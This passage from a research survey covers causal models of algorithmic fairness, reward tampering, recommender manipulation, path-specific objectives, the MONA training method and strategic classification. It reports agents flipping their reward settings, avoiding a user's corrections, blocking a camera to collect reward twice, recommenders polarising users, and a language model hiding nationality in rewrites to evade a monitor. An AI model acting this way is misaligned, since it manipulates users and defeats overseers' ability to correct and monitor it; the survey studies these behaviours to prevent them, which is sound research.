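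Counterfactual fairness counts all influence of race against the predictor, including influence that was already in the grades. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, a paper that Everitt wrote with them and with Chiappa, take the training labels as the baseline instead. They measure the gap between two groups by the average total variation (ATV), which is a variable's average in one group minus its average in the other. The introduced total variation (ITV) is the amount by which the gap in the predictions $\hat Y$ exceeds the gap in the labels $Y$:

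$$\mathrm{ITV} = |\mathrm{ATV}(\hat Y)| - |\mathrm{ATV}(Y)|.$$

Their simplest example is a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, using only their degree subject. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and the proportions are reversed for the women. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so men pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

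If the developer trains the model with zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as one error, the best rule is to predict that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. The model then predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.6, so training introduces a variation of 0.588. If the developer instead uses squared error and lets the model output a probability, the best outputs are 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates. The gap in the predictions is then 0.012, and training introduces no variation. Both versions have the same data and causal graph, so the difference comes from the loss function.

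Two older criteria limit introduced variation from opposite sides. With binary labels, equalized odds rules it out. If the average prediction for people with a given outcome is the same in both groups, the gap in the predictions equals the gap in the labels multiplied by

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid Y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid Y = 0],$$

which can't exceed 1 in size. With binary predictions, calibration rules out the reverse, a gap in the predictions that is smaller than the gap in the labels. Ashurst and colleagues also prove a more general version using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

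$$I(\hat Y; A) - I(Y; A) = I(\hat Y; A \mid Y) - I(Y; A \mid \hat Y).$$

Equalized odds makes the first term on the right zero, and calibration makes the second term zero. A calibrated predictor therefore reveals at least as much about a person's group as the labels do. If the labels depend strongly on the group, no predictor can come close to satisfying both calibration and demographic parity.

### Why knowing gender can help women

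Squared error doesn't always prevent introduced variation. Ashurst and colleagues show this with a music course that ends in a fair test. Half the women and half the men have high aptitude. Of the people with high aptitude, 95% pass the final test, and of those with low aptitude, 5% pass, so men and women pass equally often. A model has to predict the result from an earlier test that is biased. All men with high aptitude pass the earlier test, but only 90% of such women do, and 5% of people with low aptitude pass whatever their gender. These probabilities determine the best predictions:

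| Earlier test | Gender | Zero-one loss | Squared error, gender withheld | Squared error, gender supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed | woman | fail | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| failed | man | fail | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| passed | woman | pass | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| passed | man | pass | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Gap between men and women | | 5 points | 4 points | none |

The labels have no gap, so everything in the bottom row comes from the training setup. A woman who fails the earlier test may still have high aptitude, but a man who fails it certainly doesn't. A model without gender as an input has to predict the same 9.5% for both, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. A model with gender as an input corrects for this difference in the test.

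This holds far beyond the example. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both make it optimal to output the expected label given the inputs. Ashurst and colleagues prove that under any such loss, an optimal predictor that has the sensitive attribute as an input introduces no total variation. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{inputs}] \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{inputs}, a] \mid a\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a].$$

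The middle step is valid if $A$ is one of the inputs or would add nothing to them. Each group's average prediction then equals its average label. In Kusner and colleagues' red car example, the insurer's regression removed the influence of race once it included race as an input. Chiappa and Isaac had observed the same thing about linear models in 2019, and the theorem extends this to nonlinear ones.

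If $A$ would add nothing to the inputs, it has no value of information. In the hiring example, gender adds nothing once the degree is an input, so squared error was enough. In the music example, the earlier test is a collider between gender and aptitude, so gender can add information about aptitude once the test result is an input. The concept's role has changed since 2019. In the Berkeley example, value of information on gender was a sign that a university might be discriminating. In the music example, it is a sign that the model lacks information it needs to treat women fairly, and the remedy is to provide that information.

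Giving the model each person's gender guarantees equal treatment only on average. Women who pass the earlier test do slightly worse than before, because the test is less accurate for women, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that these women may find this unfair. The guarantee also disappears if a cutoff turns the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. With a cutoff of 50%, the model accepts exactly the people who passed the earlier test, and the gap of 5 points returns even though gender is still an input. Accepting each person at random with the predicted probability would preserve the guarantee, but few institutions would want to justify a random decision to an applicant. Systems whose output is naturally a quantity, such as an insurance payment, don't have this problem.

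### What the graph can rule out

For an arbitrary loss function, a graph permits an incentive to introduce total variation if and only if some requisite feature is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. The "only if" part holds because some optimal predictor uses requisite features alone. If none of those features depends on the group, that predictor's average output is the same for every group. Ashurst and colleagues prove the "if" part by constructing a model with introduced variation for every graph that meets the condition, adapting the construction from the 2021 proof about response incentives. For losses that make the expected label the optimal prediction, the attribute must also be missing from the inputs and have value of information. Ashurst and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

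Most realistic graphs meet the condition for arbitrary losses, so it matters how often the incentive arises. Ashurst and colleagues generated random graphs with six nodes that met the conditions, filled in random probabilities and computed the best predictor for each. Out of 1,000 models, 20% had an introduced variation above 0.01 under zero-one loss. In a separate 1,000 that met the stricter conditions, 16% did under a loss that makes the expected label optimal. They describe this as a large proportion of the time. But in about four out of five models, the graph met the conditions and the effect was negligible or absent. Neither figure is good evidence about real hiring or lending data, which don't come from random graphs.

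Ashurst and colleagues write that "incentives can only be excluded, not confirmed" from a graph. To confirm one, a developer needs the data. In the red-car regression, for example, an arrow runs from race to the prediction and race is a requisite observation, so the graph permits a response incentive on race. But the prediction doesn't change when race does, whatever values the coefficients in that example take.

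As with response incentives, when the graph rules out a problem, it guarantees only that some optimal predictor avoids it. Suppose the university trains a model with zero-one loss to predict whether students will pass, and exactly half the students from one school pass. A model that predicts a pass for the men from that school and a fail for the women is as accurate as any other, even though the graph rules out an incentive to use gender.

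### The penalised degree

The gap between groups can shrink while a new kind of unfairness appears. In another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, human reviewers score job applicants, and a model learns to predict the scores from the applicants' degrees. The reviewers give 5 points for either a maths or a statistics degree, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians.

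The model that minimises squared error predicts the average score for each degree, 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. It predicts lower scores for statistics because more women study it, although nobody who scored the applicants thought less of the degree. Someone who had labelled the path from gender through degree as fair, because a degree is reasonable to consider, would approve the result.

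To detect this, Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect, which is the size of the effect along chosen paths to the prediction minus the size of the effect along the corresponding paths to the label. Changing gender from male to female lowers the share of mathematicians from 80% to 20%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, this lowers the average prediction by $0.6 \times (5.6 - 4.4) = 0.72$. The change in degree doesn't affect the reviewers' scores, since they value both degrees equally, so the introduced effect is 0.72. The reviewers' scores had a gender gap of 2 points, so the introduced total variation is $0.72 - 2 = -1.28$, and by that measure the model is an improvement.

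This can happen even if the reviewers are unbiased. Suppose they reward coding experience, which more of the men have, and everyone agrees that this is fair. A model that sees only degrees will still give statistics graduates lower scores, and a statistician who codes well will lose points because other statisticians don't. The measure partly defines "proxy", a term Kilbertus and colleagues left to the modeller's judgement. A degree is a harmful proxy for gender if it carries more of gender's influence to the prediction than to the label.

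The example also shows a risk in methods that remove path-specific effects. A developer who fits the reviewers' scores while forcing the direct effect of gender to zero will get the same 5.6 and 4.4, because the influence blocked on the unfair path moves to the path labelled fair. Ashurst and colleagues warn that this can happen with any method that constrains training in this way, including Nabi and Shpitser's. Their graphical test for path-specific effects is much like the one for total variation, and requires a directed path from the attribute through a requisite feature. They leave open whether a better loss function makes that test stricter in interesting cases.

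### Withhold the feature or supply the attribute?

The 2021 remedy removes an input from the model, and the 2022 remedy adds the sensitive attribute as an input. The measures behave differently when both remedies are applied to the two worked examples, with squared error throughout. Gaps are in marks for the grades and percentage points for the music test.

| Task | Inputs | Gap in labels | Gap in predictions | Introduced total variation | Counterfactually fair? |
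|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | school | 6 | 6 | 0 | no |
| Grades | race | 6 | 6 | 0 | no |
| Grades | neither | 6 | 0 | −6 | yes |
| Music | earlier test | 0 | 4 | 4 | no |
| Music | earlier test and gender | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Music | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The grade predictor was never unfair as measured by introduced variation, because it reproduces a gap that exists in the grades, and this measure doesn't depend on where that gap came from. The music predictor is still counterfactually unfair after the repair. It gives a woman who failed the earlier test 13.6%, but would have given her either 5% or 90.7% had she been a man, depending on her aptitude.

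The remedies conflict in the second row. If the university withholds the school but gives the predictor race, it predicts 68 for every member of one group and 62 for every member of the other. Everitt and colleagues warned in 2021 that adding race to the repaired system would produce unfair behaviour, and they suggested checking the value of information to catch cases where race enters through an unexpected correlation. In the music example, withholding gender while keeping the earlier test brings back the 4-point gap. Withholding both gender and the test satisfies both measures, but the predictor then gives every applicant 50%, and the mean squared error rises from 0.085 to 0.25.

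The right remedy depends mainly on whether the labels are fair. If they are, as in the music course, the predictor should reproduce them faithfully, and supplying the attribute helps it do so. Ashurst and colleagues recommend supplying it with this case in mind. If the labels are unfair, supplying the attribute makes the predictor reproduce the unfairness in full. If the model in the degree example is given each applicant's gender, it stops penalising statistics but predicts 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. The gap between men and women grows from 0.72 to 2, although the introduced total variation is zero.

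A developer could do better there by training the model with gender and then predicting for everyone as if they were male, as Chiappa and Gillam's correction does when it sets the attribute to a baseline. Every applicant would get 6, and neither women nor statisticians would lose anything. But someone must first label the direct influence of gender on the reviewers' scores as unfair, and the 2019 approach was meant to replace such labels.

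## Are discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering the same kind of problem?

A lender turns down more members of one racial group because race influences postcode, which influences the decision. A recommender gets extra clicks by agitating its users. An agent raises its reward by altering the program that calculates it. In each case, an effect travels along a path it should not. Blocking the whole effect would not solve this, because a lender should respond to income and a recommender should earn clicks by finding good posts. The strongest claim is that these are one problem with one solution: label the bad paths, measure the influence along them with Pearl's path-specific effects, and train systems on the remaining influence. If so, a remedy for one of the three should work on the others.

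### Tampering with the reward

Engineers who train an agent by reinforcement learning have to build a process that issues the reward. It usually includes a program that scores the situation, sensors that supply the program's input, and a way for people to correct the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as improper influence by the agent on any part of this process. An agent that exploits a badly designed score without altering the process is not tampering in their sense.

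In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each $\Theta$ is a setting of $+1$ or $-1$. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past her, and the agent can flip either one by standing on a particular square.

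The agent's action $A_1$ can therefore raise the reward by moving objects, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, or by changing the settings, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The user benefits only from moving objects. An ordinary agent switches both settings to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with four redesigned agents.

| What the agent maximises | What the best policy does |
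|---|---|
| Reward under whatever settings are in force | sets both to $+1$, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Reward under its present settings, allowing for how new settings would change its later behaviour | avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| Reward under its present settings, as if it would go on following them | does not avoid the user, gathers diamonds |
| Reward under the user's true wishes, which it has to infer | goes straight to the user, gathers diamonds |
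| Reward under the settings that would have resulted from a safe policy | gathers diamonds |

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current settings gains nothing from having higher settings later. But if it foresees that a correction would make it undo its own work, it has a reason to avoid the user. The agent in the third row ignores this effect when planning, so it doesn't have that reason.

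These results assume, among other things, that the settings affect only the agent's own reward. If other people or agents could inspect the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate. An agent can also tamper with its sensors. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and the proposed remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image.

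### Tampering with the user

Everitt and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms already tamper with their reward if they influence users' emotions to get more likes. That would make manipulation a special case of reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that it is not one.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommendation system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, $\theta$, for each user's interests. Recommendations influence $\theta$, and $\theta$ influences later clicks, so the graph permits an instrumental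 control incentive on the user's interests.

The reward function in this diagram is a fixed rule that counts clicks, and the recommender doesn't change it. The recommender changes how the environment responds to its later recommendations, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call "transition tampering". The distinction matters because three of the four redesigned agents in the table depend on the settings giving no information about what will happen next. A user's interests do determine what she clicks on next, and a recommender that couldn't learn from her clicks would be useless. The fourth agent, which plans as if it would go on following its present settings, doesn't depend on this condition and could carry over in principle. This would amount to rewarding the clicks predicted by a frozen model of the user. But if she became interested in politics of her own accord, the system would go on recommending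 articles that suit her earlier interests.

They call user tampering *learnable* if influencing some user's interests would raise the system's expected reward. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. Like counterfactual fairness, the second condition compares actual behaviour with behaviour in an altered world. It is broad enough to cover a recommender that spaces out articles on one subject to avoid boring the reader.

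To see whether a learning algorithm would find such a policy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. The Q-learning agent spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning a left-wing user's views. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but polarised the user, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences did not change, since nothing the agent showed could shift them.

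The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the experiment is no evidence about real readers. It does show that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect. A crude policy that chose sources at random for ten recommendations and then kept to the most successful one earned about as much reward. Yet training produced the manipulative policy every time the researchers repeated it, which suggests that manipulation doesn't have to earn much more reward than the alternatives for an algorithm to learn it.

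### An objective that leaves out a path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats manipulation and reward tampering in one framework. It divides the agent's environment into an ordinary part, $S$, and a *delicate* part, $Z$. A delicate part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be wrong for anybody to rank them. The program that calculates the reward is another, because a penalty for altering it may disappear once the agent has altered it. The market price of an asset could also qualify, since the law forbids traders to manipulate it.

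The designers don't try to say which values of $Z$ are good. They train the agent on the effect its action has on utility by every route except those through $Z$. Let $\bar a$ be a default action, $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $G'$ the causal graph without the arrows that lead from actions and ordinary state into later delicate state. The *path-specific objective* for an action $a$ is

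$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon),$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect along the arrows in $G'$ and $\varepsilon$ stands for the background terms. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action, this equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon).$$

The objective is the utility that would follow from action $a$ if the delicate state $Z$ took the values it would have had after the default action. No path leads from the action to $Z$ in $G'$, so an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

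In the earlier numerical example, inflammatory posts averaged 28 clicks per 100, but 15 of those clicks were due to agitated opinions. If users' opinions are the delicate state and calm posts are the default, those 15 clicks don't count. An inflammatory post then scores 13 and a calm one scores 18, so the recommender chooses the calm post.

This is the same construction that Chiappa and Gillam used for fairness, with the agent's action in place of a person's gender, and it has the same measurement problem. When an agent acts more than once, the ordinary state at the next step influences both later rewards and later delicate state. This makes the ordinary state a recanting witness, so experiments can't determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues need a simulator or extra assumptions to calculate it.

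They suggest three ways to supply the default values of $Z$. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A designer who can't do that can use a rule for how $Z$ normally develops, or freeze $Z$ at its present value. Several earlier proposals are versions of these. Freezing a model of the user's preferences or an agent's present reward function is a case of freezing $Z$, and judging an agent by the reward function that a safe policy would have produced is a case of simulating a trusted policy.

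### The ice cream and the river

A small example shows how an agent's objective changes its behaviour. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, and the task ends | reward 1, and the task ends |
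| Take the short path | nothing happens | reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

The standard agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. For the altered agent, the person's position is delicate and the designers freeze it at its present value. The agent therefore evaluates barging and then taking the short path as if the person were still in the way, and assigns that plan a value of 0. It takes the long path instead and earns 1. If the designers' true values include a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's result is worth $-1$ and the altered agent's is still worth 1.

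The altered agent still responds to events it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that takes a random action 10% of the time and sometimes knocks the person in by accident. After an accident, the present value of the delicate state is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. They regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases. But if the agent could pull the person out, it would gain nothing by doing so, even if the designers had added a reward for the person's safety, because the calculation holds the person's position fixed.

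### Why preferences still drifted

For a less artificial test, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's study of learning systems that gain by shifting the population they serve. In the simulation, ten types of user click on ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. Without intervention, this process favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

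All three ways of supplying the default values slowed the change in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty. They added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating a default policy worked slightly better than the other two methods.

Users' preferences still drifted. In this simulation, users grow fonder of whatever they see, so an accurate recommender strengthens their existing tastes by showing them what they already like. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive eliminated only the drift that served the recommender's objective.

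Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. They point out that earlier proposals relied on stability without acknowledging it. The reward program on a separate computer may well be stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be too, since people are already influenced from many directions. But they also note that a recommender with no incentive to radicalise a person will still do so if the articles that most interest her now happen to have that effect.

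### Penalising the change itself

If much of the harm comes from side effects, designers could penalise changes in users' preferences, whatever caused them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past clicks to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. They then compare the predicted change with "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. A safe shift could be no change at all, or the change that would occur if users saw random content, which approximates having no recommender.

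The penalty scores the chosen items separately against users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if shown random content. In a simulation where the researchers knew every user's true preferences, the cumulative scores were as follows.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
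| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement made users easy to please, and what they watched was worthless by their original standards. The one that maximised only immediate engagement had no incentive to change users, but it still changed them in the same direction, to a lesser extent. Farquhar and colleagues found the same drift by side effect.

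With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower than without it. The gains in the other two columns are less impressive than they look, because the system trained on those measures. The researchers also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase the system's reward. Because the penalty reduces reward when preferences depart from a baseline, it gives the recommender an incentive to hold them there, which is also a way of controlling users. The path-specific objective avoids this problem. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps people as they are, and they mix several baselines partly to reduce this effect. But the penalty still applies when someone discovers jazz through a recommender and is glad of it.

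### One training method for a camera and a loan

The best evidence for a single solution comes from a later paper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a method whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects to follow. Under the new method, the agent in situation $s$ learns to choose the action that maximises

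$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the results. Later rewards don't enter the objective, so training gives the agent no reason to prepare the ground for a future trick. Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram that the agent has control incentives on the present step and none on later states or rewards. They describe the recommender that earned predicted clicks in the 2021 paper on agents' incentives as a special case.

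In one of their experiments, an agent in a gridworld is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera then sees the box and ends the task. Ordinary training over a long enough horizon taught the agent to block the camera and collect the reward twice. This is a form of reward tampering, and the agent did not learn it when trained with the new method.

In another experiment, on discrimination, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) had to rewrite each loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of her cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality indirectly in its rewrites, which the monitor did not detect,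 and scored higher than it could have from the permitted information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score fell sharply, confirming that it had relied on nationality. Under the new method, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

So one method, justified by one theorem about incentives, prevented both tampering and discrimination. But it prevented discrimination only because the discrimination depended on two steps, writing a summary and then making a decision. The method removed the summary-writing step's incentive to control what the deciding step would see. The deciding step was still rewarded for accuracy, and would still have used nationality if the summary had revealed it. If the model had read the application and made the decision in one step, the method would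 have had no effect.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer who approves its actions. When they based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the agent again used nationality indirectly. They also expect the method to reduce performance, because an agent won't learn good plans if its overseer doesn't recognize that they are good.

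### Paths into the decision and paths out of it

Discrimination concerns the paths from a sensitive attribute to a decision, so the test for response incentives applies. Manipulation and reward tampering concern the paths from a decision to the system's utility that pass through something people want to protect, so the relevant test is the one for instrumental control incentives.

Because of this difference, a remedy for one problem can leave the other in place, as the earlier recommender shows. Suppose its designers treat users' original opinions as a sensitive attribute and withhold the model of those opinions. The recommender then has to show everyone the same topic, so all users get the same posts whatever they believed beforehand, and it is counterfactually fair with respect to opinions. But it still uses the inflammatory tone, because that tone raises clicks from everybody, so it agitates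 all its users equally. Now suppose the designers keep the model of opinions and train on the path-specific objective. The recommender then uses a calm tone, but it still shows different posts to people with different opinions, and if race influenced those opinions, it would still treat racial groups differently.

| | Discrimination | Manipulation | Reward tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path at fault | attribute → decision, directly or through proxies | decision → user's opinions → utility | decision → reward process → utility |
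| What people want to protect | treatment that doesn't depend on race or gender | people's control over their own opinions | the link between the reward and the intended task |
| Who suffers | the person the decision is about | the user | whoever set the task, and anyone its failure harms |
| Typical remedy | withhold or correct inputs, or constrain the predictions | calculate reward with opinions at their default, or penalise the change | score the future with a reward function the agent can't influence |
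| How the remedy fails | influence moves to a path labelled fair, or the equations are wrong | opinions change as a side effect, or the default is unrealistic | the reward function turns out to influence other things |

The direction of the path also affects what researchers can establish. The objection that nobody can switch a person's race doesn't apply to an agent's actions, because an engineer can make the agent act differently and observe the result. Safety researchers can therefore study a single action with an ordinary experiment, while fairness researchers have to defend an imagined one. This advantage shrinks when agents act repeatedly, because recanting witnesses appear.

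Manipulation and tampering are much closer to each other than either is to discrimination. The path-specific objective covers both, but Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the solutions don't transfer freely. A reward program can often be isolated from the rest of the world, so the assumptions behind the tampering remedies are plausible. A user's interests determine what she reads, says and buys, so isolating them makes no sense, and the experiments suggest they may not be stable either.

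Research on all three problems uses Pearl's method of switching off chosen arrows, and somebody has to choose which ones. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and the experiment with loyalty shows how much that decision can matter. In that experiment, making people visit a platform more often counted as good service, but a critic of social media might have classed it as delicate.

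### Did the system mean to do it?

People usually judge manipulation by whether somebody intended it, and the law often treats discrimination in the same way. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, supply the formal definition of intention that Everitt and colleagues had found lacking in 2021. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Let $Y$ be a set of variables, and let $\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}$ be the utility when $Y$ takes the values that the agent's policy $\pi$ would have given it. Leaving out a refinement for chance circumstances, the agent intends those values if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

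$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set than $Y$ would do.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get it. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect. (Some legal systems also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.)

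The recommender that earns 28 clicks per 100 from inflammatory posts intends to agitate its users, because if they were going to be agitated anyway, it would get more clicks, 33 per 100, from calm posts. If calm users liked the inflammatory tone too, the recommender would choose that tone even if it didn't agitate them, so it would not intend the agitation. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on their opinions. Ward and colleagues prove that the graph can't distinguish the two cases, because intention and control incentives require the same paths.

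One proposed test of whether a system intended an outcome, when nobody can inspect its beliefs, is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told her to call for help and not to treat herself. When she added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised her to take the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get her an ambulance. The test can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated a set of dangerous instructions for a user, but refused when she added that she already knew how to carry them out. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended her to learn how. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence alerted it to the danger.

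Most of the discrimination in the fairness literature would not count as intended. An agent can only intend what comes after its decision, and race comes before it. A lower acceptance rate for one group comes after the decision, but a system trained for accuracy gains nothing from it. The insurer that overcharges one race because its members like red cars is in the same position as Bob with Alice's car. If fairness researchers required intention, they would have to ignore this case, which is the one that drew them to causal models.

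Intention is more useful in the Berkeley example. Ward and colleagues' definition picks out particular outcomes as well as variables, so it distinguishes a university that wanted fewer women from one that wanted equal numbers, which the test for value of information could not do. If the number of women were going to be low anyway, a university that wanted fewer of them would have no reason to lower admission rates in the departments women applied to, whereas one that only wanted to fill its departments would keep the same admissions policy.

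## What happens when people and the world react to a prediction?

In the fairness examples so far, a system uses applicants' degrees, postcodes or test scores, and the applicants passively wait for the result. Real applicants try to find out which features the system rewards and change those features if they have the means. Strategic classification is prediction about people who change their features in response to the prediction rule.

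### Savings and credit cards

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have $2,000 in savings and half have $6,000. Savings carry people through a bad month, so they cause repayment: 60% of the first group repay their loans and 80% of the second. Card issuers also like savers, so people in the first group hold one credit card each and people in the second hold three. The cards themselves have no effect on repayment. Two scoring rules fit these data equally well:

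$$50 + 10 \times \text{cards} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 + 5 \times \text{savings in thousands of dollars}.$$

Both give the first group 60 points and the second group 80.

The lender now publishes its rule and offers a cheaper loan for every extra point. Suppose applicants consider the effort of opening $n$ more cards equivalent to losing $2.5n^2$ points, and the effort of saving another $n$ thousand dollars equivalent to losing $1.25n^2$ points. Under the card rule, everyone opens two more cards, which gains 20 points for an effort equivalent to 10. Under the savings rule, everyone saves another $2,000, which gains 10 points for an effort equivalent to 5.

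| Rule | Average score before | Average score after | Repayment before | Repayment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 70 | 90 | 70% | 70% |
| Savings | 70 | 80 | 70% | 80% |

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turn this difference into a definition. A person with features $x$ facing a rule $f$ takes the action $a$ that maximises $f(x + a) - c(a; x)$, where $c$ is the cost of the change. The improvement that the rule brings about is

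$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y_{\text{after}}$ is a person's counterfactual outcome with her new features. If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The savings rule improves repayment by 10 points and the card rule by none.

Miller and colleagues show that features that don't cause repayment can sometimes encourage improvement, so a lender can't simply avoid them. Suppose card issuers demand another $2,000 of savings for each new card. Opening one card then takes effort worth 7.5 points and gains the applicant 10, so everyone opens one. Repayment rises by 10 points, even though the lender's rule doesn't use savings. A causal feature can also fail to encourage improvement. A lender sees a bank balance, and an applicant who borrows $2,000 from her brother for a week raises her balance without saving anything.

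### Why good incentives need a causal graph

By the paper's main theorem, any method that can always find a rule with $I(f) > 0$, or correctly report that none exists, could also work out the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose we know which variables are joined but not which way the arrows point. For each joined pair, say cards and repayment, we can use the method to look for a rule that improves repayment when people can change only their cards. If cards cause repayment, the method will find such a rule. If the arrow runs the other way, changing cards can't improve repayment, so the method will report that no rule exists. Using the method once per arrow therefore gives the directions for the whole graph, which observational data generally can't do.

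The proof works only if every cause has some setting that raises the average of its effect. This holds in a large class of models, but it fails when, for example, a variable changes how much an outcome varies without changing its average.

Miller and colleagues stress that they have shown only that finding good incentives includes a causal problem, not that good incentives are impossible. A lender might still find a good rule by luck. It could also try several rules on different applicants and compare repayment, but that experiment would be a way of solving the causal problem. Intuition easily fails here. For example, the paper cites evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality, a plausible-sounding incentive, doesn't improve productivity.

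Earlier work on strategic classification mostly assumed that outcomes stay fixed when features change, and treated all adaptation as something to resist. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption and offers a learning algorithm that allows for changes in both features and outcomes. The word "gaming" also carries a moral judgement, usually the lender's. Miller and colleagues mention an argument by Burrell and others that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, whether or not their behaviour counts as improvement.

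### The same failure under the name of Goodhart

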